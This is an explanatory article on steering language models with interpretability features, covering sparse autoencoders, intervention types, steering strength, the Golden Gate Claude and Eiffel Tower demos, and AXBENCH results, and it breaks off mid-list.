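# Steering language models with extracted features, and why some decompositions support it and others do not

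## Activations, features and decompositions

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next piece of text. The lists in between are the model's activations, which a person can't understand just by looking at them. Interpretability researchers try to break activations into parts, called features, that stand for something a person can name, such as a topic, a language or a mistake in a line of code.

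Steering tests a feature by changing it inside the running model and checking whether the output changes to match. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its maximum value, the model started to identify itself as the bridge. Steering does not work this well with every feature. Its success depends partly on how the method that produced the feature divides up the activations.

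### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" earlier in the sentence. The other block, a small feed-forward network (multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), processes each token's vector separately.

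Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods from 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), writes the update at layer $l$ as

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h_{\text{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

A token's vector at any layer equals its starting vector plus everything earlier blocks have added. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into one score per vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into next-token probabilities.

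An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. In the residual stream, this vector has the same length at every layer. It contains 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open models studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). You can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

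The additive design also makes steering easy. A researcher can add a vector to the residual stream at layer 10, just as an attention or MLP block does, and later layers take the changed sum as input.

### Concepts as directions

Adding a vector amounts to adding a concept only if the model stores concepts as vectors. The claim that it does is called the linear representation hypothesis. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) state it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ in activation space, and the activation is the sum $\sum_i x_i W_i$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Their first piece of evidence, which predates transformers, is that in some word embeddings (vectors that stand for single words), the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near the vector for "queen".

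The hypothesis requires only that a model store features linearly. Computing a feature, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, may still take a very non-linear calculation. It is reasonable to expect linear storage because a layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, so a neuron in that layer can pick out a feature in one step only if the feature is a direction.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version is nearly unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover a feature that turns out not to be a direction. The survey therefore recommends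 stating each claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset.

Their survey also describes a case in which the result depended on the choice of feature. Researchers trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and looked for the board position in its activations. Linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when trained to tell black stones from white ones, but 99% when trained to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's.

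If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a 512-dimensional space could hold only 512 concepts, and a language model presumably represents far more. The superposition hypothesis is that the model uses more directions than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

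Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature at full strength looks like each of its neighbours at 31% strength. This interference is tolerable if the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from these toy networks to real ones. Superposition in language models remains a hypothesis,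 though most of the methods below assume it.

### What a decomposition is

A decomposition method writes every activation $x$ in the form

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a fixed base vector, and the $d_j$ are a dictionary of vectors that all activations share. The coefficient $a_j$ is the amount of part $j$ in $x$, and only these coefficients change from one activation to the next. A feature is a vector $d_j$ together with a rule for computing $a_j$.

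If superposition is real, the dictionary must hold more vectors than $x$ has entries, so in general infinitely many combinations of them add up to $x$. The usual way to choose one is to prefer sparse combinations, in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. This fits with superposition, where features can share space only because few of them are active at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that computes such a decomposition. It works in two steps. The encoder computes each coefficient from the activation,

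$$a_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + c_j),$$

where $e_j$ is the encoder vector of feature $j$, $c_j$ is a constant, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_j a_j d_j$, and $d_j$ is the feature's decoder vector. Put simply, the SAE reads a feature with $e_j$ and writes it back with $d_j$.

It may seem odd to need two vectors for one feature. Cunningham and colleagues in fact used a single one for both jobs, on the expectation that the direction which detects a feature and the direction which defines it should be the same or nearly so. Templeton and colleagues gave their SAEs separate ones. A small example shows what the second vector is good for. Let the space have two dimensions, with $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and take an activation that contains only the first feature: $x = 2d_1 = (2, 0)$.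 Reading it with $d_2$ gives $d_2 \cdot x = 1.2$, a false alarm. Reading it with $e_2 = (0, 1.25)$ gives 0, as it should, and $e_2 \cdot d_2 = 1$, so the second feature still registers at its proper strength when it is there. The better detector points about 37 degrees away from the vector it detects. (With more features than dimensions, no set of encoder vectors cancels all the overlaps, and the constant and the ReLU have to cut off the rest.)

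During training the language model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only the SAE, so as to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j \lVert d_j \rVert\,\Big].$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second encourages sparsity by penalizing each active feature in proportion to its size. Without the factor $\lVert d_j \rVert$, the SAE could reduce this penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the decoder vectors, which would leave $\hat{x}$ unchanged. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction, and Templeton and colleagues say they don't know what the right weight would be.

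For Claude 3 Sonnet, they trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is what the features miss, and it could hold up to 35% of the variance. This error is more than noise. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier measurements in which a significant part of some features' causal effect on performance passed through the error.

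This objective does not include the language model's output, so a dictionary vector that accounts for a lot of variance lowers the loss whether or not any later layer uses it. Templeton and colleagues call the objective "only a proxy" for what they want, and Braun and colleagues suspect that SAEs may capture the dataset's structure more than the network's computation.

Braun and colleagues tested the suspicion by changing the SAE's training objective. In GPT-2 small, they replaced the activation with $\hat{x}$, ran the rest of the model, and penalised the difference between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones. They kept the sparsity penalty. Among SAEs that degraded the model's predictions about equally, the standard SAE used 69.4 active features on average and the new "end-to-end" SAE used 27.5. Many of the standard SAE's features therefore helped reconstruct the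 activation but had little effect on the model's predictions. However, the end-to-end SAE matched the original activations much worse in later layers, so the model may have reached similar outputs through different computations. A variant that also penalised errors in later layers removed most of that discrepancy and used 36.8 active features, still far fewer than the standard SAE.

### Neurons, supervised directions and regions

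The oldest candidates for features are single neurons. A neuron is one coordinate of an activation at a point where the network applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately, as it does inside an MLP. In the formula, $d_j$ is a coordinate axis and $a_j$ is the neuron's value, so the reconstruction is exact and needs no training. However, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, as superposition would predict. In the residual stream, there is no reason to prefer the coordinate axes, because one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing the model's outputs. Templeton and colleagues checked whether their SAE features merely duplicated MLP neurons from earlier layers. For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest dictionary, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3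 or less.

Supervised methods start from a concept that the researcher has already chosen. The simplest is the difference in means. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, collect 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, and compute

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the activations from the two halves. The dot product of $w$ with a new activation serves to detect the concept, and adding a multiple of $w$ serves to steer. A linear probe uses the same kind of data but trains $w$ as a classifier, so that it separates the two groups as well as possible. The probe is thus the closer relative of an encoder vector, and the difference in means of a decoder vector. Neither explains the rest of the activation, and $w$ picks up anything else that happens to differ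 between the two sets of text. That last point matters most when the sets are small. Templeton and colleagues built such directions from the same few prompts they had used to find SAE features, and in most cases could not steer with them, even where the SAE feature worked. They add that this tells against the method only when examples are scarce.

Regions depart further from the formula, which gives all activations the same base vector $b$. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, let the base vary. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), models the activations as a collection of Gaussian clouds, each with a centroid $\mu_k$ (its mean) and a few local axes, the columns of a matrix $W_k$, along which its members differ. An activation that clearly belongs to region $k$ becomes

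$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z,$$

with $z$ as its coordinates on the local axes. One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers films, for example, and its axes separate themes that go with different genres. Other methods draw their regions in other ways. What sets a centroid apart from a decoder vector is that it marks a place in activation space, whereas a decoder vector is a displacement that one can apply from anywhere. It isn't obvious what "adding" a region to an activation would even mean.

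### Describing an activation and changing it

Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a concept has a linear form in the activations from the claim that the model uses that form to produce its output. The literature often conflates the two. A probe can support the first claim, but supporting the second requires an intervention.

A direction in activation space can track a concept without affecting the model's output. Suppose that the later layers read the residual stream only through dot products with some set of vectors, and that a direction $d$ is perpendicular to all of them. The activations may still vary along $d$ with a concept, in which case the SAE objective rewards a feature for that direction and a probe can detect the concept there. But adding $d$ to the stream changes none of the dot products, so the output stays the same (leaving aside the rescaling that transformers apply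 before each block). Braun and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where their standard SAE faithfully represented a direction of low functional importance but the variant with the later-layer penalty did not.

Templeton and colleagues ran two experiments on a feature for errors in code. In the first, they found that it was active on misspelled variable names, divisions by zero and invalid inputs in several programming languages. In the second, they held the feature at three times its maximum activation on a program with no bug, and the model produced an error message. The first result would have stood even if the second experiment had failed. The open question is which properties of a decomposition make steering experiments like the second succeed.

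## Four ways to intervene with a feature

Researchers can intervene with a feature by adding its vector to the activation, clamping the feature to a chosen value, removing it, or moving the activation towards a point. The same feature can give quite different results under different operations, so an experiment may fail because of the operation rather than the feature.

An activation with two numbers is enough to compare the four interventions. Let the activation be $x = (3, 1)$, and let the feature's decoder vector be $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. Suppose the SAE's encoder gives the feature an activation of $a = 2$. The dot product $d \cdot x$, which measures how far $x$ extends along $d$, is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$.

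### Adding and clamping

The simplest operation is to add a multiple of the feature's vector,

$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. With $\alpha = 5$, the example becomes $(6, 5)$. Adding needs nothing but a direction, so it works the same way for an SAE decoder vector and for a difference in means. It leaves everything at right angles to $d$ as it was. It also shifts every token's activation by the same amount, so a token that had more of the feature than its neighbour still has more of it afterwards.

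Clamping sets the feature to a fixed value $c$, whatever its value was before. Templeton and colleagues did this by splitting the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. They replaced $a$ with $c$ inside the reconstruction and then put the error back. Everything except the one feature cancels, which leaves

$$x' = x + (c - a)d.$$

Clamping the example to 10 adds $8d$ and gives $(7.8, 7.4)$. So clamping is a form of adding whose strength depends on the token. Clamping to 10 adds $10d$ where the feature is inactive and nothing where it is already at 10.

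The other features' coefficients and the error stay the same. (Running the encoder again on $x'$ might give other features new values, since their encoder vectors can overlap with $d$.) Keeping the error is important because dropping it would substantially change every activation, even if you left the feature alone.

The value $c$ can be negative, even though a ReLU encoder never produces a negative number. Templeton and colleagues clamped their code-error feature to −5 times its maximum on a program with a misspelled variable name. The model then predicted the output the program would have produced without the mistake.

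### Two kinds of removal

One way to remove a feature is to subtract what the SAE wrote for it, $x' = x - ad$. This is the same as clamping to zero, and in the example it gives $(1.8, -0.6)$. The other way is to project out the whole direction,

$$x' = x - (d \cdot x)\,d,$$

which gives $(1.44, -1.08)$. The formula needs $d$ to have length 1.

The results differ because the SAE put the feature at 2 while the activation extends 2.6 along $d$. Writing out the decomposition shows where the other 0.6 comes from. With $\varepsilon$ for the reconstruction error and $k$ running over all the other features,

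$$d \cdot x = a + d \cdot \Big(b + \sum_k a_k d_k + \varepsilon\Big).$$

The base vector, the other active features and the error can all have components along $d$. Subtraction leaves those components unchanged, while projection removes them.

If the encoder underestimates the feature, subtraction leaves part of it behind in the error, so an unchanged output doesn't show that the feature was useless. Projection removes everything along $d$ before the next block, but it also removes part of every other feature whose vector isn't perpendicular to $d$. It even changes tokens where the feature is absent. When $a = 0$, subtraction does nothing, while projection still deletes any component the activation has along $d$. Subtraction is therefore the better test of an SAE feature, and projection is the better test of whether anything along its direction matters.

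A cruder method is to subtract a fixed multiple of a concept's vector from every token, which can remove more of the concept than was present. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) describes experiments that changed the tense and aspect of a model's verbs. Subtracting the original concept's vector often made steering worse, by 4% on average in Llama-8B and 12.5% in Qwen-7B, possibly because it changed the residual stream too much. Subtracting only the projection improved selectivity.

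### Moving towards a point

The fourth operation moves the activation part of the way to a chosen point $\mu$:

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)x + \alpha\mu.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fraction of the distance to $\mu$. With $\mu = (5, 5)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the example moves to $(4, 3)$. Moving towards a region's centroid is one possible meaning of "adding" the region.

The formula is equivalent to $x' = x + \alpha(\mu - x)$, so the added vector depends on the starting point. From $(3, 1)$ it is $(1, 2)$, while from $(9, 5)$ it would be $(-2, 0)$. Only the direction from $\mu$ to the activation stays the same. The differences between tokens shrink by the factor $1 - \alpha$, and at $\alpha = 1$ every steered token has the same activation, so the stream no longer holds anything specific to the sentence at those positions. When $\alpha$ exceeds 1, the activation moves past $\mu$ to the far side, which is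 why strength should have a maximum if concepts are regions.

The table splits each result into its component along $d$ and its component at right angles to $d$.

| Operation | Result | Along $d$ | At right angles to $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Adding 5 | (6, 5) | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Clamping to 10 | (7.8, 7.4) | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| Subtracting the SAE's contribution | (1.8, −0.6) | 0.6 | 1.8 |
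| Projecting out $d$ | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | 1.8 |
| Moving halfway to $\mu$ | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 1.4 |

Clamping the feature to 10 gives the activation a component of 10.6 along $d$, because other sources still contribute 0.6. Only moving towards $\mu$ changes the last column.

### Estimating the effect on the output

All this happens at one layer, and what the experimenter wants to change is the output. Let $\ell(x)$ be a logit, the model's score for one vocabulary entry. For a small change, calculus gives the estimate

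$$\ell(x + \alpha d) - \ell(x) \approx \alpha\,\nabla\ell(x) \cdot d.$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ lists how fast the logit changes with each number in the activation. One backward pass, as in training, computes the whole gradient.

Suppose the gradient in the example is $(0.5, 0.25)$. Its dot product with $d$ is 0.5, so adding 5 should raise the logit by 2.5. That multiplies the token's odds relative to a token with an unchanged logit by about 12. For the other operations, the estimated change in the logit is the dot product of the gradient with the displacement $x' - x$. This gives +4 for clamping to 10, −1 for subtracting, −1.3 for projecting out and +1 for moving halfway to $\mu$.

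Templeton and colleagues used this estimate to find the features that mattered for a particular answer. They multiplied each feature's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector with the gradient, which estimates the effect of turning the feature off. Then they turned the features off for real. On two prompts, the estimates had a correlation of about 0.81 with the real effects, while the features' activations alone had a correlation of 0.12. One of these prompts asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the five with the largest real effects, though it was only the 70th most active feature on the prompt. (They call this a somewhat cherry-picked example.)

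The estimate has been less accurate in other comparisons. Attribution patching uses the same estimate to predict what happens when an activation from one prompt replaces an activation from another. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates correlated only weakly with the real effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. In one outlier that the researchers examined more closely, the effect levelled off as they moved the activation gradually towards its replacement, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect.

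The next term of the expansion explains why strength makes this worse:

$$\ell(x + \alpha d) = \ell(x) + \alpha\,\nabla\ell(x) \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, d^\top H d + \dots$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), this quadratic term dominates the error, and one extra computation can provide it. Multiplying the strength by ten multiplies the first-order estimate by ten but the quadratic term by a hundred. The first-order estimate is still used to screen many candidates because exact measurement is slow. It takes a separate intervention for every component on every prompt, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out.

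Attribution patching can also underestimate an effect. An attention head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token is saturated, meaning that a small change to its input hardly moves the weights. The gradient is then close to zero, even though a large change might switch the head to a different token. *AtP* (2024) traces some of attribution patching's false negatives, real effects that it misses, to saturated attention.

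### What happens at high strength

Before each block, a transformer normalizes the activation, rescaling it to a standard size, which limits the effect of increasing the strength. The simplest version divides the activation by its length. After this rescaling, the original $(3, 1)$ has a component of 0.82 along $d$ and 0.57 at right angles to it. Adding $5d$ before rescaling changes these to 0.97 and 0.23, and adding $50d$ changes them to 0.999 and 0.03. The tenfold increase in strength barely raises the amount of the feature that the next block receives, but it removes most of what remained of everything else. This loss comes entirely from the rescaling, since adding a multiple of $d$ doesn't change the component at right angles to it.

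Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that this holds for the whole transformer. As the strength grows without limit, the logits converge to values that depend only on the steering vector and the model's final layer, whatever the prompt. In their experiments, the most likely next tokens at a strength of 200 with a vector for joy included "happiness" and "laughter".

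They also worked out what happens at lower strengths, for a difference-of-means vector in a very simplified model where each concept is a separate set of tokens. As strength increases, the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. Most individual tokens become more likely at first and then less likely, because a few tokens take over. Tokens outside the concept peak at lower strengths than tokens within it, so there is a range of strengths where the concept is prominent and probability is still spread across different words.

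When $\alpha$ is small, steering damages the model's general predictions roughly in proportion to $\alpha^2$, because a perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its prediction error, where the slope is zero. The feature's effect on a logit starts out proportional to $\alpha$. Weak steering should therefore do little damage relative to its effect, though the effect may be too small to notice.

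Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and found the same shapes, with some exceptions. The concept curve sometimes departed from its S-shape because punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. They suggest first finding the strength at which the output breaks down, then searching below it for the strength that brings out the concept most while keeping damage within a set limit. The best strength also varies with the prompt.

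Templeton and colleagues expressed clamping values as multiples of the feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10, and usually had to go outside the feature's observed range to get interesting results. At around ±100, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect that values outside the observed range are necessary because they changed only one feature, whereas in ordinary text several related features tend to be active together.

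### Layers and token positions

Other researchers give the strength as a multiple of a vector, often one of length 1, so the effect of a given strength depends on how long the activations are. In the experiments on tense and aspect, Llama-8B needed strengths of only 5 to 25, much lower than those for Qwen-7B, whose activations are generally longer. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* also reports that activations get longer from layer to layer in both models, so a strength that works at layer 10 may be too weak at layer 25.

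The layer also determines how much computation follows the change. A change at an early layer passes through many non-linear blocks, which can turn it into a more complex effect but can also distort it. After the last block, only normalization and one matrix multiplication remain, so the change does little more than raise some tokens' scores and lower others. Most experimenters choose a layer in between. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40 so that half the network can still act on the change. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) steers three quarters of the way through each of seven models. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering at middle to late layers produced top tokens more closely related to the concept than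 steering at early ones.

The experimenter must also choose which tokens to steer. Changing only the last token of the prompt affects the next prediction directly, but the attention blocks can still bring in information from the earlier, unsteered tokens. Steering every position removes that source. It is also a much larger intervention than steering one position at the same $\alpha$, since to first order the effect on a logit $\ell$ is the sum of $\alpha\,\nabla_t\ell \cdot d$ over all the steered positions $t$, where $\nabla_t$ is the gradient with respect to the activation at position $t$. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every position when they steered, but turned a feature off at one position at a time when they measured its part in a particular answer.

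### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration of steering comes from the 2024 paper "Scaling Monosemanticity", and it used a Golden Gate Bridge feature from the paper's largest dictionary. The feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, and it was the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The researchers had interpreted the feature only from texts on which it was active. When they clamped it in conversations where it had been inactive, the model claimed to be the bridge, which still fitted their interpretation.

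Within days, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with the feature turned up. The demo was online for 24 hours, according to the company's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*. The bridge came up in answers to almost any question. When the blogger Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", he reports in a post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*. The recipe he got for chocolate-covered pretzels included an instruction to pour the chocolate over the "bridge/brick combination" and a note that the bridge would stay open to pedestrians.

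The demo shows that a direction from an SAE can control a large model's output across unrelated topics, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical reply to the paper, objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly, since the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when this feature is active. Templeton and colleagues also found that weak activations were less specific, and they argue that strong ones have the most influence on behaviour. That is a fair defence of the name, but clamping the feature to ten times its maximum activation tests only its effect at extreme strength.

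### The Eiffel Tower Llama

An experimenter later tried to repeat the demo on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. One of the published SAE features for layer 15 of the model's 32 layers clearly represented the tower. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77, so Anthropic's range of five to ten times the maximum would have meant strengths of roughly 25 to 50, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

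Even below that, no single strength worked for every prompt. When the model was asked who it was, it described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive nonsense at 11. When it was asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8, and the model clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

To find the best setting, the experimenter ran 50 prompts at each of a range of strengths and had a second language model rate the answers from 0 to 2 on mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency. At low strengths nothing changed, and at high strengths the model stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings like "E E E E". The useful range in between was narrow. The tower began to appear when the strength reached about half the length of a typical activation at that layer, and fluency dropped abruptly at about the same point.

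At the best steering strength, the model's average ratings over 400 prompts were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low, was 0.44. The same model without steering reached a harmonic mean of 1.67 when given a system prompt with an instruction to mention the tower in every answer.

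Clamping the feature instead of adding its vector produced more mentions of the Eiffel Tower without lowering the other ratings. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite for Gemma models in AXBENCH, so neither operation is better in general. Sampling less randomly and penalizing repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once, with strengths chosen by an automated search, was only marginally better than steering one, though the experimenter had expected more. The eight features may have been near-duplicates, or the search may have missed the best combination because the ratings were very noisy.

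It is unclear why steering worked at ten times the feature's maximum in Claude 3 Sonnet but failed at five times in Llama. Part of the reason may be that the maximum is a different size relative to each model's activations. In the Llama SAE, the feature's maximum was about a third of the length of a typical activation, so ten times the maximum would have been more than three times as long as the activation. If the bridge feature's maximum was a smaller fraction of the length of Claude's activations, the same multiple would have changed them less. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic published neither the size of the model nor the units on some of its plots.

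A second replication on Llama 3.1 also had mixed results. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reproduced the basic steering effects with open SAEs, but success depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

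## How steering is scored, and how well extracted features do

Steering succeeds if the concept appears in the output, the text stays fluent and the answer still follows the instruction. Meeting only some of these criteria is easy. An unsteered model already writes fluent, relevant answers, and a model can include the concept of a bridge just by repeating the word "bridge".

### Three ratings and one score

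Wu and colleagues built all three demands into AXBENCH. As in the Eiffel Tower experiment, a second language model rates each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0.

With an ordinary average of the three ratings, a method could get ahead by ignoring the question. An answer rated 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for the instruction would average 1.33, while one rated 1 on all three would average 1. Their harmonic means are 0 and 1. In *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to AXBENCH, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered a model with a feature for China and asked it for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It recommended Beijing. That answer was rated 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction,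 so it scored 0 overall. With a feature for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking. That answer scored 1.5 overall.

With whole-number ratings, the only possible scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Because every nonzero score is at least 1, an average of 0.2 means that at most 20% of the answers scored above 0.

The score also depends on taking the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings before averaging across answers. For the Eiffel Tower model, this gave only 0.44, while the harmonic mean of the three average ratings would have been 1.00. The two differ because the tower, fluent text and a relevant reply often appeared in different answers.

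### Anthropic's study of social bias

In 2024, before AXBENCH, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered 29 features in a study of social bias, using separate tests for the intended effect of steering and the damage from it. They measured damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. As Ronge and colleagues report, the model's accuracy was highest without steering but did not drop significantly for steering coefficients between −5 and 5, a range Durmus and colleagues called the "sweet spot".

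Ronge and colleagues object that a feature might leave the test score unchanged simply because it has little influence on the model. The MMLU result can't rule that out, since it only shows where steering starts to do harm. The study did find that some features have an effect. Turning up one labelled "Neutrality and impartiality", for example, lowered the model's bias score on a question-answering benchmark. But features with labels about discrimination could change outputs related to discrimination without making them predictably more or less biased, and Durmus and colleagues advised treating automatic labels as hypotheses.

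### The AXBENCH comparison

AXBENCH covers two instruction-tuned open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a published collection. For each layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from the website Neuronpedia, which publishes labels that a language model wrote for the SAE's features. They steered towards each concept at 14 strengths while the model answered ten general instructions. They used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for that concept and the other five to calculate the score. A GPT-4o model judged the answers (Jørgensen and Hansen call it GPT-4o in one passage and GPT-4o-mini in another).

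The SAE entry in the comparison adds the decoder vector of the feature that the label came from. Its competitors fall into three groups.

- **Prompting.** A language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the experimenters put it in front of the user's request.
- **Finetuning.** Full finetuning trains all the model's weights on example answers that contain the concept. LoRA trains only a small correction to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small correction to the activations.
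- **Supervised directions.** The difference in means and the linear probe use the same 144 examples per concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector for two jobs at once: adding it should make the example answers more probable, and its dot product with an activation should detect the concept.

The table shows each method's average score, out of 2, and the share of concepts on which it beat the SAE, counting a tie as half a win.

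| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full finetuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
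| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

An average of 0.165 means that at most about 17% of the SAE-steered answers met all three demands at least minimally. For prompting, the share was at least 45%, because no answer can score more than 2. The gap between SAE features and the difference in means is much smaller, and most of it comes from the earlier of the two layers in each model.

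ReFT-r1 steers by adding one vector at one layer, as an SAE feature does, but it scored more than three times as high. The low SAE scores therefore come from the particular vectors, or from how well they match the concepts, rather than from a general limit on what adding a vector can do.

The design partly favoured the SAEs, because every concept was one that an SAE feature supposedly represented. But the supervised methods learned from examples written to fit the label, while the SAE feature could succeed only if its label was right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor results. The SAEs for the smaller model were also at a disadvantage because Gemma Scope had trained them on the base model rather than the instruction-tuned version.

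### When the label is wrong

Ronge and colleagues' study of "coffee" features describes a mislabeled feature in Llama Scope, a set of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The feature, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When they clamped it to a negative value and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". The feature had a precise effect that matched its activations, but a judge scoring the output for coffee would have given it a zero.

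They found several more features whose labels did not match where they were active. A feature labelled as about Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also responded to exposure in photography, and suppressing it made the model write about changing the "way a picture looks" instead. A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active in "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself. One labelled as about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

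Labels also described the differences between features poorly. Layer 18 had five features for coffee with slightly different labels, such as "coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label and measured how all five features responded. Only two of the five responded more strongly than the others to the terms chosen for their own label.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much better labels would help. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag. Their procedure has four steps:

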